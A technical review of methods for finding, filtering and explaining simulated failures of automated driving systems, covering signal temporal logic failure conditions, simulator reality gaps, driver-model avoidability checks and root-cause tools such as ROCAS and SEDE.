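The formula for the second crossing fixes *a*ₓ at −0.32, *a*ᵧ at −0.27 and the error in the pedestrian's measured speed across the road at 0.26 metres per second. The pedestrian slows down while the car misjudges where they are. This failure is more interesting because the car apparently relies on a measurement without allowing for its error. However, the formula requires the same error at every step, while the experiment assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Even an error that was only required to be positive at all 16 steps would occur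 just once in 65,536 runs. A sensor with a constant bias could produce such a sequence, but the probability model doesn't include one.

Both formulas use exact equalities on continuous values, so each describes little more than a single run. The reported likelihood of the failures in the first crossing doesn't vary (± 0.0), although the formula leaves the measurement errors free. Either the calculation left those errors out or the runs were practically identical. An exact value also has zero probability in a continuous distribution, so nobody can work out how often such a condition would occur. A range such as "acceleration between −0.1 and 0.1" would solve both problems if the car failed throughout it.

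### Which failure is more likely?

The paper reports likelihoods of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.75 for the failures in the three left turns. The text describes these as average disturbance probabilities, meaning averages over the time steps of a run, so they are not the probabilities of the failures themselves.

A calculation that is not in the paper confirms this. Left turn 1 lasts 11 steps. Two have a forced disturbance, each with a probability of 0.001, and the other nine follow ordinary traffic, with an average probability of 0.953. The average over all 11 is 0.78, as reported. This average barely reflects how unlikely the rare events are. Forcing a third hard acceleration would make the condition a thousand times less likely but lower the average only to 0.69.

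The probability of each condition can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its forced disturbances:

| | Left turn 1 | Left turn 2 | Left turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported likelihood | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the condition (own calculation) | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Probability of the condition and a failure (own calculation) | 0.97 in a million | 994 in a million | 0.66 in a million |

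The misleading signal is about a thousand times as likely to cause a crash as the two hard accelerations, though their reported likelihoods are nearly the same. A team that used the reported figures to rank repairs could easily get the order wrong. The sum of log-probabilities used in adaptive stress testing shows the difference, at about −7 for the misleading signal (left turn 2) and −14 for the two hard accelerations (left turn 1).

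The comparison with importance sampling has the same weakness. Corso and Kochenderfer report average probabilities of 0.11 to 0.15 for the failures importance sampling found, and conclude that the failures their own method found are much more likely. But a method that picks seven options equally often will average one-seventh, or about 0.14, whether or not the runs fail, so the difference comes mostly from how they set up the baseline. A baseline that left most steps undisturbed would have been fairer.

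All these figures also depend on the assumed probability of 0.001. Drivers sometimes forget to cancel a signal, so it is already on when the encounter begins. Engineers could count such cases in driving logs and replace the assumption with a measured rate.

### What the search costs and what its score ignores

The failure rates in the left-turn table are measured after the search has finished, so they don't count the simulated runs used in the search. With 1,000 formulas in each of 30 generations, the program scores up to 30,000 formulas, and each needs at least one run. Corso and Kochenderfer don't give *N*, the number of runs per formula. With *N* = 10, the search would take up to 300,000 runs. Importance sampling needs no search, so even at its failure rate of 0.8% in left turn 1, 30,000 runs would produce about 240 failures.

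The left turns are also small enough for a much simpler method, which is to simulate every run with two disturbances or fewer. With 11 steps and six possible disturbances, there are only 2,047 such runs. Simulating them all would find every failure that needs no more than two disturbances, and a person could probably see the pattern in the list. This isn't possible for the crosswalk, which has six continuous values at every step. A search over formulas could be more useful there, but it returned its least informative conditions for that problem.

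The score does little to guide the search at first, because every safe run scores zero, however close it came to a collision. An article on black-box validation from the Stanford AI Lab suggests ranking safe runs by a danger score and failing runs by their probability. It adds that using a weighted combination of the two throughout may be easier in practice.

A more basic problem is that a formula doesn't score higher for covering more failures. In left turn 2, the highest-scoring formula requires the signal in the first step, but a signal in the second or third step may well cause the same crash. A formula that covered all three would apply about three times as often in traffic but score about the same, because the score is an average over matching runs. For continuous values, narrow conditions score higher, because widening an exact value into a range lowers the average by bringing in less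 likely runs and perhaps some safe ones.

The winning formula is therefore best used as a starting point. Engineers can shift its time interval, replace exact values with ranges and remove one part at a time, checking after each change whether the car still fails. They should also run the search several times, because it returns only its best formula and the planner may have other faults. Corso and Kochenderfer list better coverage of the disturbances as future work.

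### Formulas with adjustable thresholds

Also in 2020, DeCastro, Leung and colleagues used STL to control how simulated drivers behave in *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*. They trained a neural network on Argoverse, a public collection of driving recordings, to drive the car in front of the tested one. Two numbers set the driver's style. The network learned these numbers by itself, so engineers can't tell in advance which values produce a gentle or a dangerous driver.

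The researchers therefore described the two extremes in parametric STL, which leaves thresholds blank:

- Severe: ◇(gap ≤ *c*₁) and ◇(relative speed ≤ *c*₂) and ◇(front car's acceleration ≤ *c*₃)
- Benign: □(gap ≥ *c*₄) and □(relative speed ≥ *c*₅) and □(front car's acceleration ≥ *c*₆)

Relative speed is the front car's speed minus the speed of the car behind, so it is negative when the gap is closing. A program fits the six thresholds to the recordings. It smooths the robustness score so that it can adjust each threshold by following a gradient.

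A second program then rearranges the two style numbers so that one follows the scale from benign to severe. Engineers can turn up this number to make the driver progressively more dangerous, while the other number represents the remaining differences in style. DeCastro and colleagues also added a formula about acceleration, which split the benign drivers into those who slowed down throughout and those who accelerated at some point. Engineers could adjust each group separately.

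The method needs much less trial and error than running a simulation for every combination of style numbers. But a formula it learns can be readable and still be a poor description. The severe formula requires the gap to fall to 91.36 metres or less at some point, which is true of almost any car following another. It therefore depends mostly on its other two conditions, that the gap closes at 2.31 metres per second or more and that the front car brakes at 3.08 metres per second squared or more. These conditions can be met at different times, so a driver who brakes hard with nobody close behind can still count as severe.

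The benign formula allows any gap above −3.75 metres. A negative gap means that one car is inside or beyond the other, so this condition excludes nothing that matters. The formula also allows the gap to close at up to 10.63 metres per second. In effect, it describes a front car that never stops accelerating. An advantage of writing the thresholds down is that an engineer who checks them can see this in a minute.

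The severe formula describes a demanding driver, so engineers still have to run the tested car against that driver to see whether the car fails. DeCastro and colleagues show example trajectories but don't report such a test. They also warn that the adjusted style numbers are reliable only near the training data.

*Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes a more direct way to set thresholds. People label the general behaviour in each recording. A program then takes the thresholds from the measurements, for instance by using the shortest distance to the target lane as the minimum distance. Each recording only just satisfies its own formula, so every threshold corresponds to something a driver did. The researchers then generate further driving behaviour from the formulas and use it to train a policy that people can control by adjusting the thresholds.

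### Scoring missed failures as well as false alarms

Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, start from simulated runs labelled safe or unsafe. They look for short STL formulas that use measurements available from the car's own sensors to predict the label a given number of steps before the run ends. They aim to warn a car in service, but the same kind of search could describe failures found in testing.

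The newer scoring penalises two errors: predicting a failure in a safe run, and predicting safety in an unsafe one. Corso and Kochenderfer's score responds only to something like the first. Under the newer scoring, a formula that required the misleading signal in the first step would lose points for every crash caused by a signal in the second step, which would push the search towards a wider interval. Developers can set the two penalties separately, which matters because a missed failure is usually more serious than a false alarm.

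The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random formula, fits its numbers to the data and then changes it repeatedly. Early on, it accepts many changes that make the formula worse, so that it doesn't settle too soon, and later it accepts fewer. Developers also set a maximum length for the formula. An earlier method for the same problem had produced decision trees with hundreds of nodes, which were technically readable but too large for anyone to follow. Nesterini and colleagues report that combining several short formulas gave better accuracy than existing methods in two driving case studies.

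*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) compares ways to choose the runs from which such rules are learned. The researchers used fast statistical models to select informative tests for 16 systems, including network systems and systems with physical parts. Always using whichever model was currently most accurate produced rules with higher average precision (the share of predicted failures that were real) and recall (the share of real failures predicted) than the alternatives, including random search. The researchers had not yet tried the approach on automated driving.

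Formulas can also label failures after an ordinary search. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a system that uses STL rules to detect events such as cut-ins and braking in each failing run, then groups runs with similar sequences of events. A person chooses the vocabulary, but the search for failures doesn't depend on it. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), language models group the failures and describe each failure mode in ordinary words. These descriptions can include things an STL vocabulary leaves out, but a simulator can't check a run against a sentence until someone translates it into measurements.

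### Language models that write the formulas

Language models can now propose or repair the formulas. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rule that genetic programming had produced for a lane-keeping system. The rule was supposed to identify inputs for which the car stays in its lane, but it did not match the simulator's result in 27 of 198 runs.

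For each disagreement, the program looks for the smallest change to the input that reverses the result, then runs a simulation to confirm the reversal. A language model receives both versions and proposes a small correction to the rule within a fixed grammar. The program then checks the new rule against the recorded runs and older rules. All eight language models tested reduced the disagreements from 27 to zero.

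That result is weak evidence about new runs, because the researchers measured it on the same 198 runs that guided the corrections. They count a run outside a rule's conditions as inconclusive rather than as a disagreement, so a rule can also improve by covering fewer runs. Some models narrowed rules without justification, for example by changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". Experts scored the models' corrections between 0.2 and 1 for staying within the stated operating conditions, and between 0 and 0.9 for making no more changes than necessary.

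In their worked example, a rule classes a moving car as safe if the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. The car fails at 4.2 and passes at 4.0, so the language model lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both results, but it still classes the car as safe when it is close to the vehicle ahead. An engineer who read the rule would probably object at once. Testing it on fresh runs, especially at much larger distances, would also reveal the mistake. Gaaloul and colleagues plan to add such tests.

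*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts with a temporal-logic formula that people have chosen. It builds every distinct starting scene consistent with the formula, then a varied set of continuations for each. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed the starting positions and speeds and drew matching disturbances at random, so their failure condition for left turn 2 applies only to a car that starts 29 metres away at 20 metres per second. Generating many starting scenes would show whether the planner relies on turn signals in other situations too.

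*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft the formula from a description such as a close cut-in. Each part of the formula names the vehicle it may move and the vehicles whose movements it may take into account. A checker rejects drafts that break these rules and returns the errors to the language model for repair. The checker can catch a part that moves the wrong vehicle, but it may miss a formula that misrepresents what the engineer meant.

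The roles solve a problem that arises when a program adjusts the attacking car and the tested car together. The part of the formula that keeps the tested car safe can push the attacker away, which cancels the attack, or the attacker can chase the tested car as it tries to escape. Zeng and colleagues therefore plan the attack against a tested car that hasn't reacted, fix the attacker's path, and only then calculate the tested car's response, which may begin only once the car could have noticed the attack. In one of their cut-ins, the tested car avoids a collision by braking at 2.8 metres per second squared.

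The method used a single set of parameters and produced valid scenarios 14 percentage points more often than a conventional method tuned separately for each scenario type. It also produced at least one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situation types that the public data could represent. Planners trained on driving data failed more often in these scenarios than in the original scenes. Each accepted scenario includes a safe response by the tested car, so these failures can't be dismissed as unavoidable.

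## Checking that a simulated failure counts

Some crashes that a search program reports require movements that no vehicle could make, some come from a quirk of the simulator, and some would have happened to any driver. Engineers who don't filter out these crashes may spend weeks repairing software that works, but filtering too strictly throws away real faults.

### Physically possible motion

The simplest check needs only the recorded path of the other vehicle. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) flag every time step at which that vehicle speeds up or brakes at more than 7 metres per second squared, accelerates sideways at more than 3, or has a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 12.65 metres per second cubed.

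They applied these limits to crashes from four search methods. Their own method, CARS, broke a limit in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% for SafeSim, 36% for STRIVE and 73% for Bezier-CAT, which steers the other vehicle along a curve to intercept the tested car. The peak acceleration in Bezier-CAT's crashes averaged almost 29 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity.

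Even a smooth path would fail the jerk limit if jerk were computed directly from positions recorded ten times a second, because position errors of about a centimetre produce an apparent jerk of around 20 metres per second cubed. Xiao and colleagues therefore smooth the positions before computing jerk.

### Crashes that do not repeat

A test is called flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including variation in how long a neural network takes to compute and delays in messages between programs. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), researchers found that 1% to 5% of their simulated driving tests were flaky and discarded them.

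Even a 1% chance of a stray crash matters, because a search keeps only the crashes. If 10,000 harmless tests each have that chance, the search will report about 100 of them as failures. If engineers rerun each of those 100 tests five times, about 95 will pass every time.

Tests that fail only on some runs should not all be discarded, because real cars also fail intermittently. A fault that causes a crash in one run in five has a 33% chance of causing no crash in five reruns. Testers can instead record the share of runs that fail and look for what varies between them. If the cause is a message delay, for example, the failure is a finding if the car's own computer can produce that delay, and a problem with the test if only the test computer can.

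### Crashes caused by the simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when the simulator misses real failures.

A second simulator can expose some false alarms. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems and accepted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same software left its lane in two simulators but not in the third. When they searched in a single simulator, 47% of the failures were valid on average. Searching in two at once raised this to 70%.

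Agreement between simulators is evidence that a failure is real, but not proof, since they may all leave out the same thing, such as glare. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real if that simulator is the most realistic.

Detailed simulators are slow, so teams often search in a simple one and recheck only its failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) found that this works badly. They ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The two types agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because neither showed a failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper states that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the error rates in its footnote imply the reverse. Either way, at most about a quarter of the simple simulators' failures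 recurred in the detailed ones.

With the same search time, searching in the simple simulator and rechecking its failures in the detailed one confirmed an average of 7.6 failures, compared with 73.7 when searching only in the detailed one. SimFusion, which trains a classifier to predict when the two simulators will agree and uses the simple one only then, found 156. However, when the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for an emergency-braking scenario and 16% for a motorway scenario.

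### Comparing simulation with physical tests

Even the detailed simulator in that study only approximates reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests in full simulation, with a small physical car on indoor tracks, with the same car driving on simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, which inserts virtual objects into real sensor data. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

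| Test | Physical | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation gave a false alarm in the first row and false confidence in the other two. On an easier course, every run passed in every set-up.

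The modular system's failures came from perception. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, all eight physical runs passed. The false alarm probably has a related cause, because the camera network was trained only on real images and the simulated ones looked different. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far on the same throttle commands. But the network still failed on simulated images even in a real car, so motion was not the main problem.

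The samples are small. Eight passes in simulation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, and a model car indoors differs from a car on a motorway. Evidence from a full-size car is also mixed. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated two tests that had failed in simulation on a test track. Five of the eight track runs were unsafe, including one collision. In another test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In a third test, the smallest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres across track runs, so a single physical run can neither confirm nor refute a simulated failure.

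### Showing that a simulator is credible

The most relevant evidence is whether simulated and physical runs give the same result on the failure test when each is repeated several times. Comparing sensor data is not enough, because a simulator can produce convincing images and still make the car brake at the wrong moment. Few studies compare test results. Of the 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight measured pass/fail or disengagement rates.

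ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, an international specification for judging simulators, on 7 October. It sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a virtual test environment, both when the car's actions affect what happens next (closed loop) and when they don't (open loop). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The last matters because a good simulator can still give misleading results in a test it doesn't suit.

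According to ISO, the environments may be pure software or include real hardware or a real vehicle. The specification does not validate individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, nor does it assess the driving system. Its results can support an application under the recently adopted UN Regulation No. 185 but do not replace that regulation's requirements.

In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues checked their approach against track tests at Transport Canada's test centre. They tied qualification to the operational design domain and the purpose of the test. A simulator that qualifies for braking on a dry motorway should therefore not automatically qualify for wet roundabouts. Even in a qualified simulator, engineers have to check each surprising crash.

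### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

United Nations Regulation 157 compares automated cars with a careful and competent human driver and includes mathematical models of that driver. CARS builds crash scenarios and judges them with such models.

The method starts from recorded traffic. At every time step, a classifier uses 13 measurements, such as distance and closing speed, to score how threatening each nearby vehicle is, and picks the highest-scoring one as the attacker. Another vehicle takes over only after scoring highest for five steps in a row. A diffusion model, trained on recorded traffic and fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, then steers the attacker towards the tested car.

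After a crash, CARS replays the scene with the attacker's path unchanged and lets a driver model control the tested car's braking. If the model avoids the crash, CARS attributes the crash to the tested system. The main model, the fuzzy safety model from Regulation 157, brakes harder as the danger grows. It waits 0.75 seconds before braking and decelerates at no more than 6 metres per second squared. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese driver model and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances.

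| Source of the traffic | Fuzzy safety model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: city streets in Boston and Singapore | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| AD4CHE: Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| RounD: a German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On nuScenes, the fuzzy safety model avoided only 7% to 45% of the crashes from the other three search methods. Those methods produced far more crashes that are of little use for assessing the tested car.

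The choice of model still changes the verdict for 24% of the 408 nuScenes crashes, since all three models avoided 73.8% and none avoided 2.2%. CARS is also less directly aimed at attribution than its name, "Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation", suggests. The reward terms listed in the paper encourage the attacker to approach and hit the tested car, and none refers to a driver model. The high rates probably come from gradual approaches that leave time to brake.

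### What a driver model can settle

If the driver model avoids a crash, braking would have prevented it, at least in that simulation. If the model fails, the crash may still have been avoidable, because the model can only brake along the tested car's original path, while a driver could also steer. This probably explains part of the lower rates at the roundabout, where vehicles often approach from the side. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that Regulation 157 sets its benchmarks for only three types of scenario, all for automated lane keeping. CARS doesn't cover pedestrians or cyclists either.

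A human benchmark can also be too lenient. In the motorway cut-in with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second needs a gap of 13.3 metres. If the fuzzy safety model begins to react when the other car enters the lane, it needs about 18 metres, because its reaction time is longer and its braking builds up gradually. The model would therefore classify a crash after a cut-in at 16 metres as unavoidable, although good software could have prevented it.

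A driver model can show whether the tested car could have prevented a crash, but not who was legally to blame. Xiao and colleagues use the word "responsibility" for the first of these. A driver who swerves into another lane may be legally to blame even if a careful driver behind would have braked in time. Engineers should record both who was to blame and whether the tested car could have prevented the crash. If it could have, its behavior is still worth fixing, even when someone else caused the crash.

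### Rules about the other driver's behaviour

*Dynasto* judges the attacker instead. It checks every crash against rules in signal temporal logic and discards the crash as invalid if, at any time before the impact, the attacker did one of the following:

- cut in closer than a safe distance
- braked in front of the tested car, in the same lane, when the gap was shorter than the safe distance
- accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane

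For two cars in one lane, with the follower at speed *v*₁ and the leader at *v*₂, the rules use

safe distance = (*v*₁² − *v*₂²)/10 + 0.2 *v*₁ + 5

in metres and seconds. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds. It leaves enough room for the leader to brake to a standstill, so it demands long gaps. In the cut-in at 30 and 20 metres per second, the safe distance is 61 metres. Dynasto would therefore discard a crash after a cut-in at 40 metres, even if the other car held a steady speed and any working automated car should have coped.

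The words "at any time" can also exclude valid crashes. If the attacker cuts in too closely, the tested car recovers, and ten seconds later the tested car changes lanes into the attacker, the early cut-in still excludes the crash.

Dynasto uses the same rules to guide its search. A reinforcement-learning attacker gets a bonus for a valid crash and a penalty for an invalid one. A genetic algorithm then replays the attacker's successful moves from other starting positions, lanes and speeds. In 4,000 tests, the combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the attacker alone. The tests covered two driving policies in a two-dimensional simulator with only two vehicles, so the gain may differ in dense traffic.

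### How "unavoidable" can hide a mistake

The strictness of these filters matters most when the tested car created the danger. Dynasto's braking rule depends on the size of the gap but not on which car closed it. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the rule's safe distance is 10 metres. If the tested car closes the gap to 8 metres and the car ahead then brakes, Dynasto discards the resulting crash, even though the tested car caused it by tailgating.

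CARS has a similar limitation, because the driver model starts at the speed the tested car was already travelling. Suppose an automated car passes a stopped bus at 14 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A driver with the fuzzy safety model's reaction time and braking limits needs about 30 metres to stop, so the crash seems unavoidable. But a careful driver would have slowed down for the bus, and at 8 metres per second, a driver with the same reaction time and braking limits needs only about 13 metres to stop.

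*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) uses "roadmanship" to mean driving without creating hazards and responding correctly to hazards others create. A driver model that takes over in the last seconds tests only the response to a hazard. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes starting with a list of the competencies a careful driver would show in each scenario, which could include slowing down beside a bus.

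Engineers can reduce the problem by replaying "unavoidable" crashes, giving the driver model control several seconds earlier and letting it choose its own speed. They need to set the starting point in advance, because almost any crash is avoidable if the replay starts early enough. A sensible choice is the moment when a careful driver could first have seen the hazard or a sign of it, such as the bus.

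### Duplicates and failure modes

Crashes that pass these checks may still be duplicates of one another. Dynasto describes each crash by the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps, and treats two crashes as duplicates if these numbers are close enough. The researchers set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had compared by hand.

Dynasto then groups the remaining crashes into failure modes by comparing their sequences of events. The sequence "nothing, cut-in, nothing, braking, braking, collision" describes an attacker that cuts in, waits and then brakes. The distance between two sequences is the number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Replacing the second "nothing" with "braking" gives a sequence at distance 1 from the original. Dynasto links each crash to its nearest neighbours to form a network, then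 uses the Leiden algorithm to divide the network into densely connected groups, which are the failure modes.

This reduced about 200 unique failures for each driving policy to about 12 modes, including changing lanes into a car alongside, not braking for a slowing car, and copying the attacker's lane change too closely.

People should still look at several crashes in each group. The Leiden algorithm puts every crash in a group, which can hide a rare failure among common ones. The event list also has no code for braking by the tested car, so crashes where it brakes late and crashes where it never brakes can end up in the same group, even though the repairs would differ.

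### An invented example: from 100 crashes to four failure modes

Suppose a search of motorway scenarios reports 100 crashes. All the numbers here are made up. The engineers run the cheapest checks first.

| Check | Change | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle's motion is impossible | −18 | 82 |
| The crash never recurs in five reruns | −9 | 73 |
| It doesn't occur in a more detailed simulator | −20 | 53 |
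| The driver model crashes too | −23 | 30 |
| The driver model avoids it when it takes over five seconds earlier | +6 | 36 |
| The run nearly duplicates another | −22 | 14 |

The 14 remaining crashes fall into four modes:

- The car reacts late when another vehicle cuts in (seven crashes).
- It doesn't brake enough when a vehicle that has just cut in slows down (four).
- It passes a queue in the next lane at full speed and hits a car that pulls out (two).
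- It changes lanes into a car beside it (one).

Both crashes beside the queue were among the six that the engineers restored. Without the earlier takeover, that failure mode would have been excluded as "unavoidable". These counts don't measure how often each failure happens in traffic, so the single lane-change crash may be as serious as the seven late reactions.

The engineers keep the discarded crashes, especially the 20 that the detailed simulator didn't reproduce, because either simulator could be wrong. They can run a few of those and the four modes several times each on a test track, which would have been impractical for all 100.

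## Explaining failures and building new tests from the explanations

Once a crash has passed these checks, engineers need to know which of its details caused it, because the cause determines what else they should test. For example, in one accident from *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo treats anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, so it predicted that the car would stay where it was.

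This explanation predicts what will happen in new runs. A car moving at 1.2 metres per second should cause no collision, and in the researchers' rerun it caused none. At 0.9 metres per second the collision should recur, whatever the car's colour or the weather. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 also prevented the original crash, but a car moving at 0.45 would still count as stationary, although it would travel less far into Apollo's path. Engineers can turn each of these predictions into a test. Tests that change only details the explanation treats as irrelevant should still fail, while tests that remove a supposed cause should pass. If a test has the opposite result, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

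Explanations come from four main sources, and they claim different things.

| Explanation | What it claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or decision tree fitted to many runs | Failures are concentrated where these conditions hold | Run new tests inside the conditions and just outside them |
| Cause found by changing a factor and rerunning | Changing this factor prevented this failure | Change the same factor in other scenarios |
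| Diagnosis by a language model | This account fits the record of the run | Design a rerun that could contradict the account |
| Heat map | These parts of the image influenced the network | Alter a highlighted object, then one that the map ignores |

Only the rerun already includes an experiment.

### Rules fitted to passing and failing runs

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a run, such as whether the gap was below 17 metres. At each step, the learning program picks the question that best separates failing runs from passing ones. The answers along each branch that ends in failure together form a failure condition.

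A decision tree can split on a condition that is linked to failure only because of how the tests were chosen. Suppose a search has moved towards rain and short gaps together, and 18 of its 20 rainy runs fail but only 2 of its 20 dry runs do. The tree may well split on rain, even if every rainy run had a gap under 15 metres and the gap alone caused the crashes. A few rainy runs with long gaps and dry runs with short ones would show whether rain or the gap was the cause.

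*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of contrast into a method called SEDE. The method explains the failures of image-recognition networks, here ones that watch a driver's face for uses such as detecting drowsiness. Engineers usually look for something in common among the photographs on which the network fails. They may notice that the driver's head is turned but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle.

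SEDE recreates the failures in a simulator, where it can read off every angle:

1. It makes a heat map for each failing photograph and groups photographs with similar maps.
2. For each group, a genetic algorithm looks for simulated faces that belong to the group but otherwise differ as much as possible. Without this variety, the search might return only blue-eyed faces, and eye colour would seem to matter.
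3. Two more searches find similar images on which the network fails, and then close neighbours of those on which it succeeds.
4. A rule-learning program finds the simulator settings that separate the failing images from the passing ones.
5. The simulator produces more images that satisfy the rules, and developers use them to retrain the network.

SEDE's rules can be harder to read than necessary because SEDE writes out the negation of every earlier rule. One example in the paper contains eleven comparisons but simplifies to four: the head points up by more than 10 degrees, and it is either turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees. The evidence for the looking-up condition is weaker than for the rest. The passing images met it too, so the rule learner left it out, and SEDE then added it because all the failing images shared it.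 Engineers should test faces that look straight ahead before they treat looking up as part of the cause.

Fahmy and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the regions that the rules describe, and that retraining improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The real photographs used to test the two head-pose networks all showed one person, and the networks classified only about half of them correctly. If something about that person's face caused errors and the simulator had no setting for it, the rules could not include it. The searches are also slow, taking about 80 hours for one group of photographs with the simpler of two simulators and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

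### Changing something and running again

ROCAS, the tool that produced the Apollo explanation, finds causes by experiment. In another accident, a research system called LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout, where a following car could have hit it. One of LAV's networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and LAV brakes when the estimate exceeds 0.1. Without a red light the estimate is normally close to zero, but here it stayed around 0.2.

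ROCAS first replayed the accident and changed only the surroundings. When it removed a red truck ahead, the car drove through the roundabout. ROCAS then put the truck back and changed only the software's settings. Raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h made no difference, but when ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the car drove through. From a certain angle, the truck looked enough like a red traffic light to trigger the brakes.

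ROCAS searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident. To save time, it tries several settings at once rather than strictly changing one factor at a time. It also requires the car to behave almost as it originally did until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the search could prevent any crash by leaving the car parked.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. ROCAS narrows the search by comparing the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged in the accident with those in the accident-free rerun. It looks for the module whose messages diverged first, then searches only that module's settings, which are less than a fifth of the total.

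Feng and colleagues tried ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types. For ten types, they found a setting that was responsible for the accident. For the other two, no setting could help because the software lacked a needed function, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind or from the side.

A change that prevents a crash may not fix the underlying fault or reveal the whole cause. Removing the truck shows that it mattered, but not that its colour did. Repainting it blue would test that. Raising the threshold stops the car from acting on the false alarm, but the network still produces it. In a similar accident, in which LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the threshold to 0.9, so the car would brake for a real red light only if the network's confidence exceeded 90%. Feng and colleagues reran 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the car completed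 more of them with each new setting than with the old one. But small alterations of these accidents are a weak test of how the car handles ordinary red lights. Feng and colleagues also say that people still have to work out why a setting mattered.

Engineers can also replace a whole component with an idealised substitute, as *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes. This is possible because the simulator has the true state of the road. If a crash disappears when the planner receives the exact position of every object, errors in perception contributed to it. Lambertenghi and colleagues found the cause of their model car's collisions this way. A single network that turns images into steering has no separate components to replace, so in that case ROCAS can identify only the object that triggered the failure.

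### Diagnoses by language models

A language model can diagnose a crash from its record, without any reruns. In *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an open language model, on US crash reports to identify which vehicle was responsible for a simulated crash and what type of collision it was. DiaVio is meant to filter out the many crashes that other vehicles caused, not to find the fault in the driving software.

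Two of the researchers spent three days labelling 211 simulated crashes. DiaVio took two hours and agreed with them about responsibility in 93.8% of cases, compared with 76% for always blaming the other vehicle. In all 13 disagreements, another car overtook and cut in closely, and the tested car did not brake in time. DiaVio classified these crashes as rear-end collisions and blamed the tested car, while the researchers blamed the driver who cut in. Neither verdict shows whether the tested car could have stopped, but rerunning the crashes with a driver model controlling that car would.

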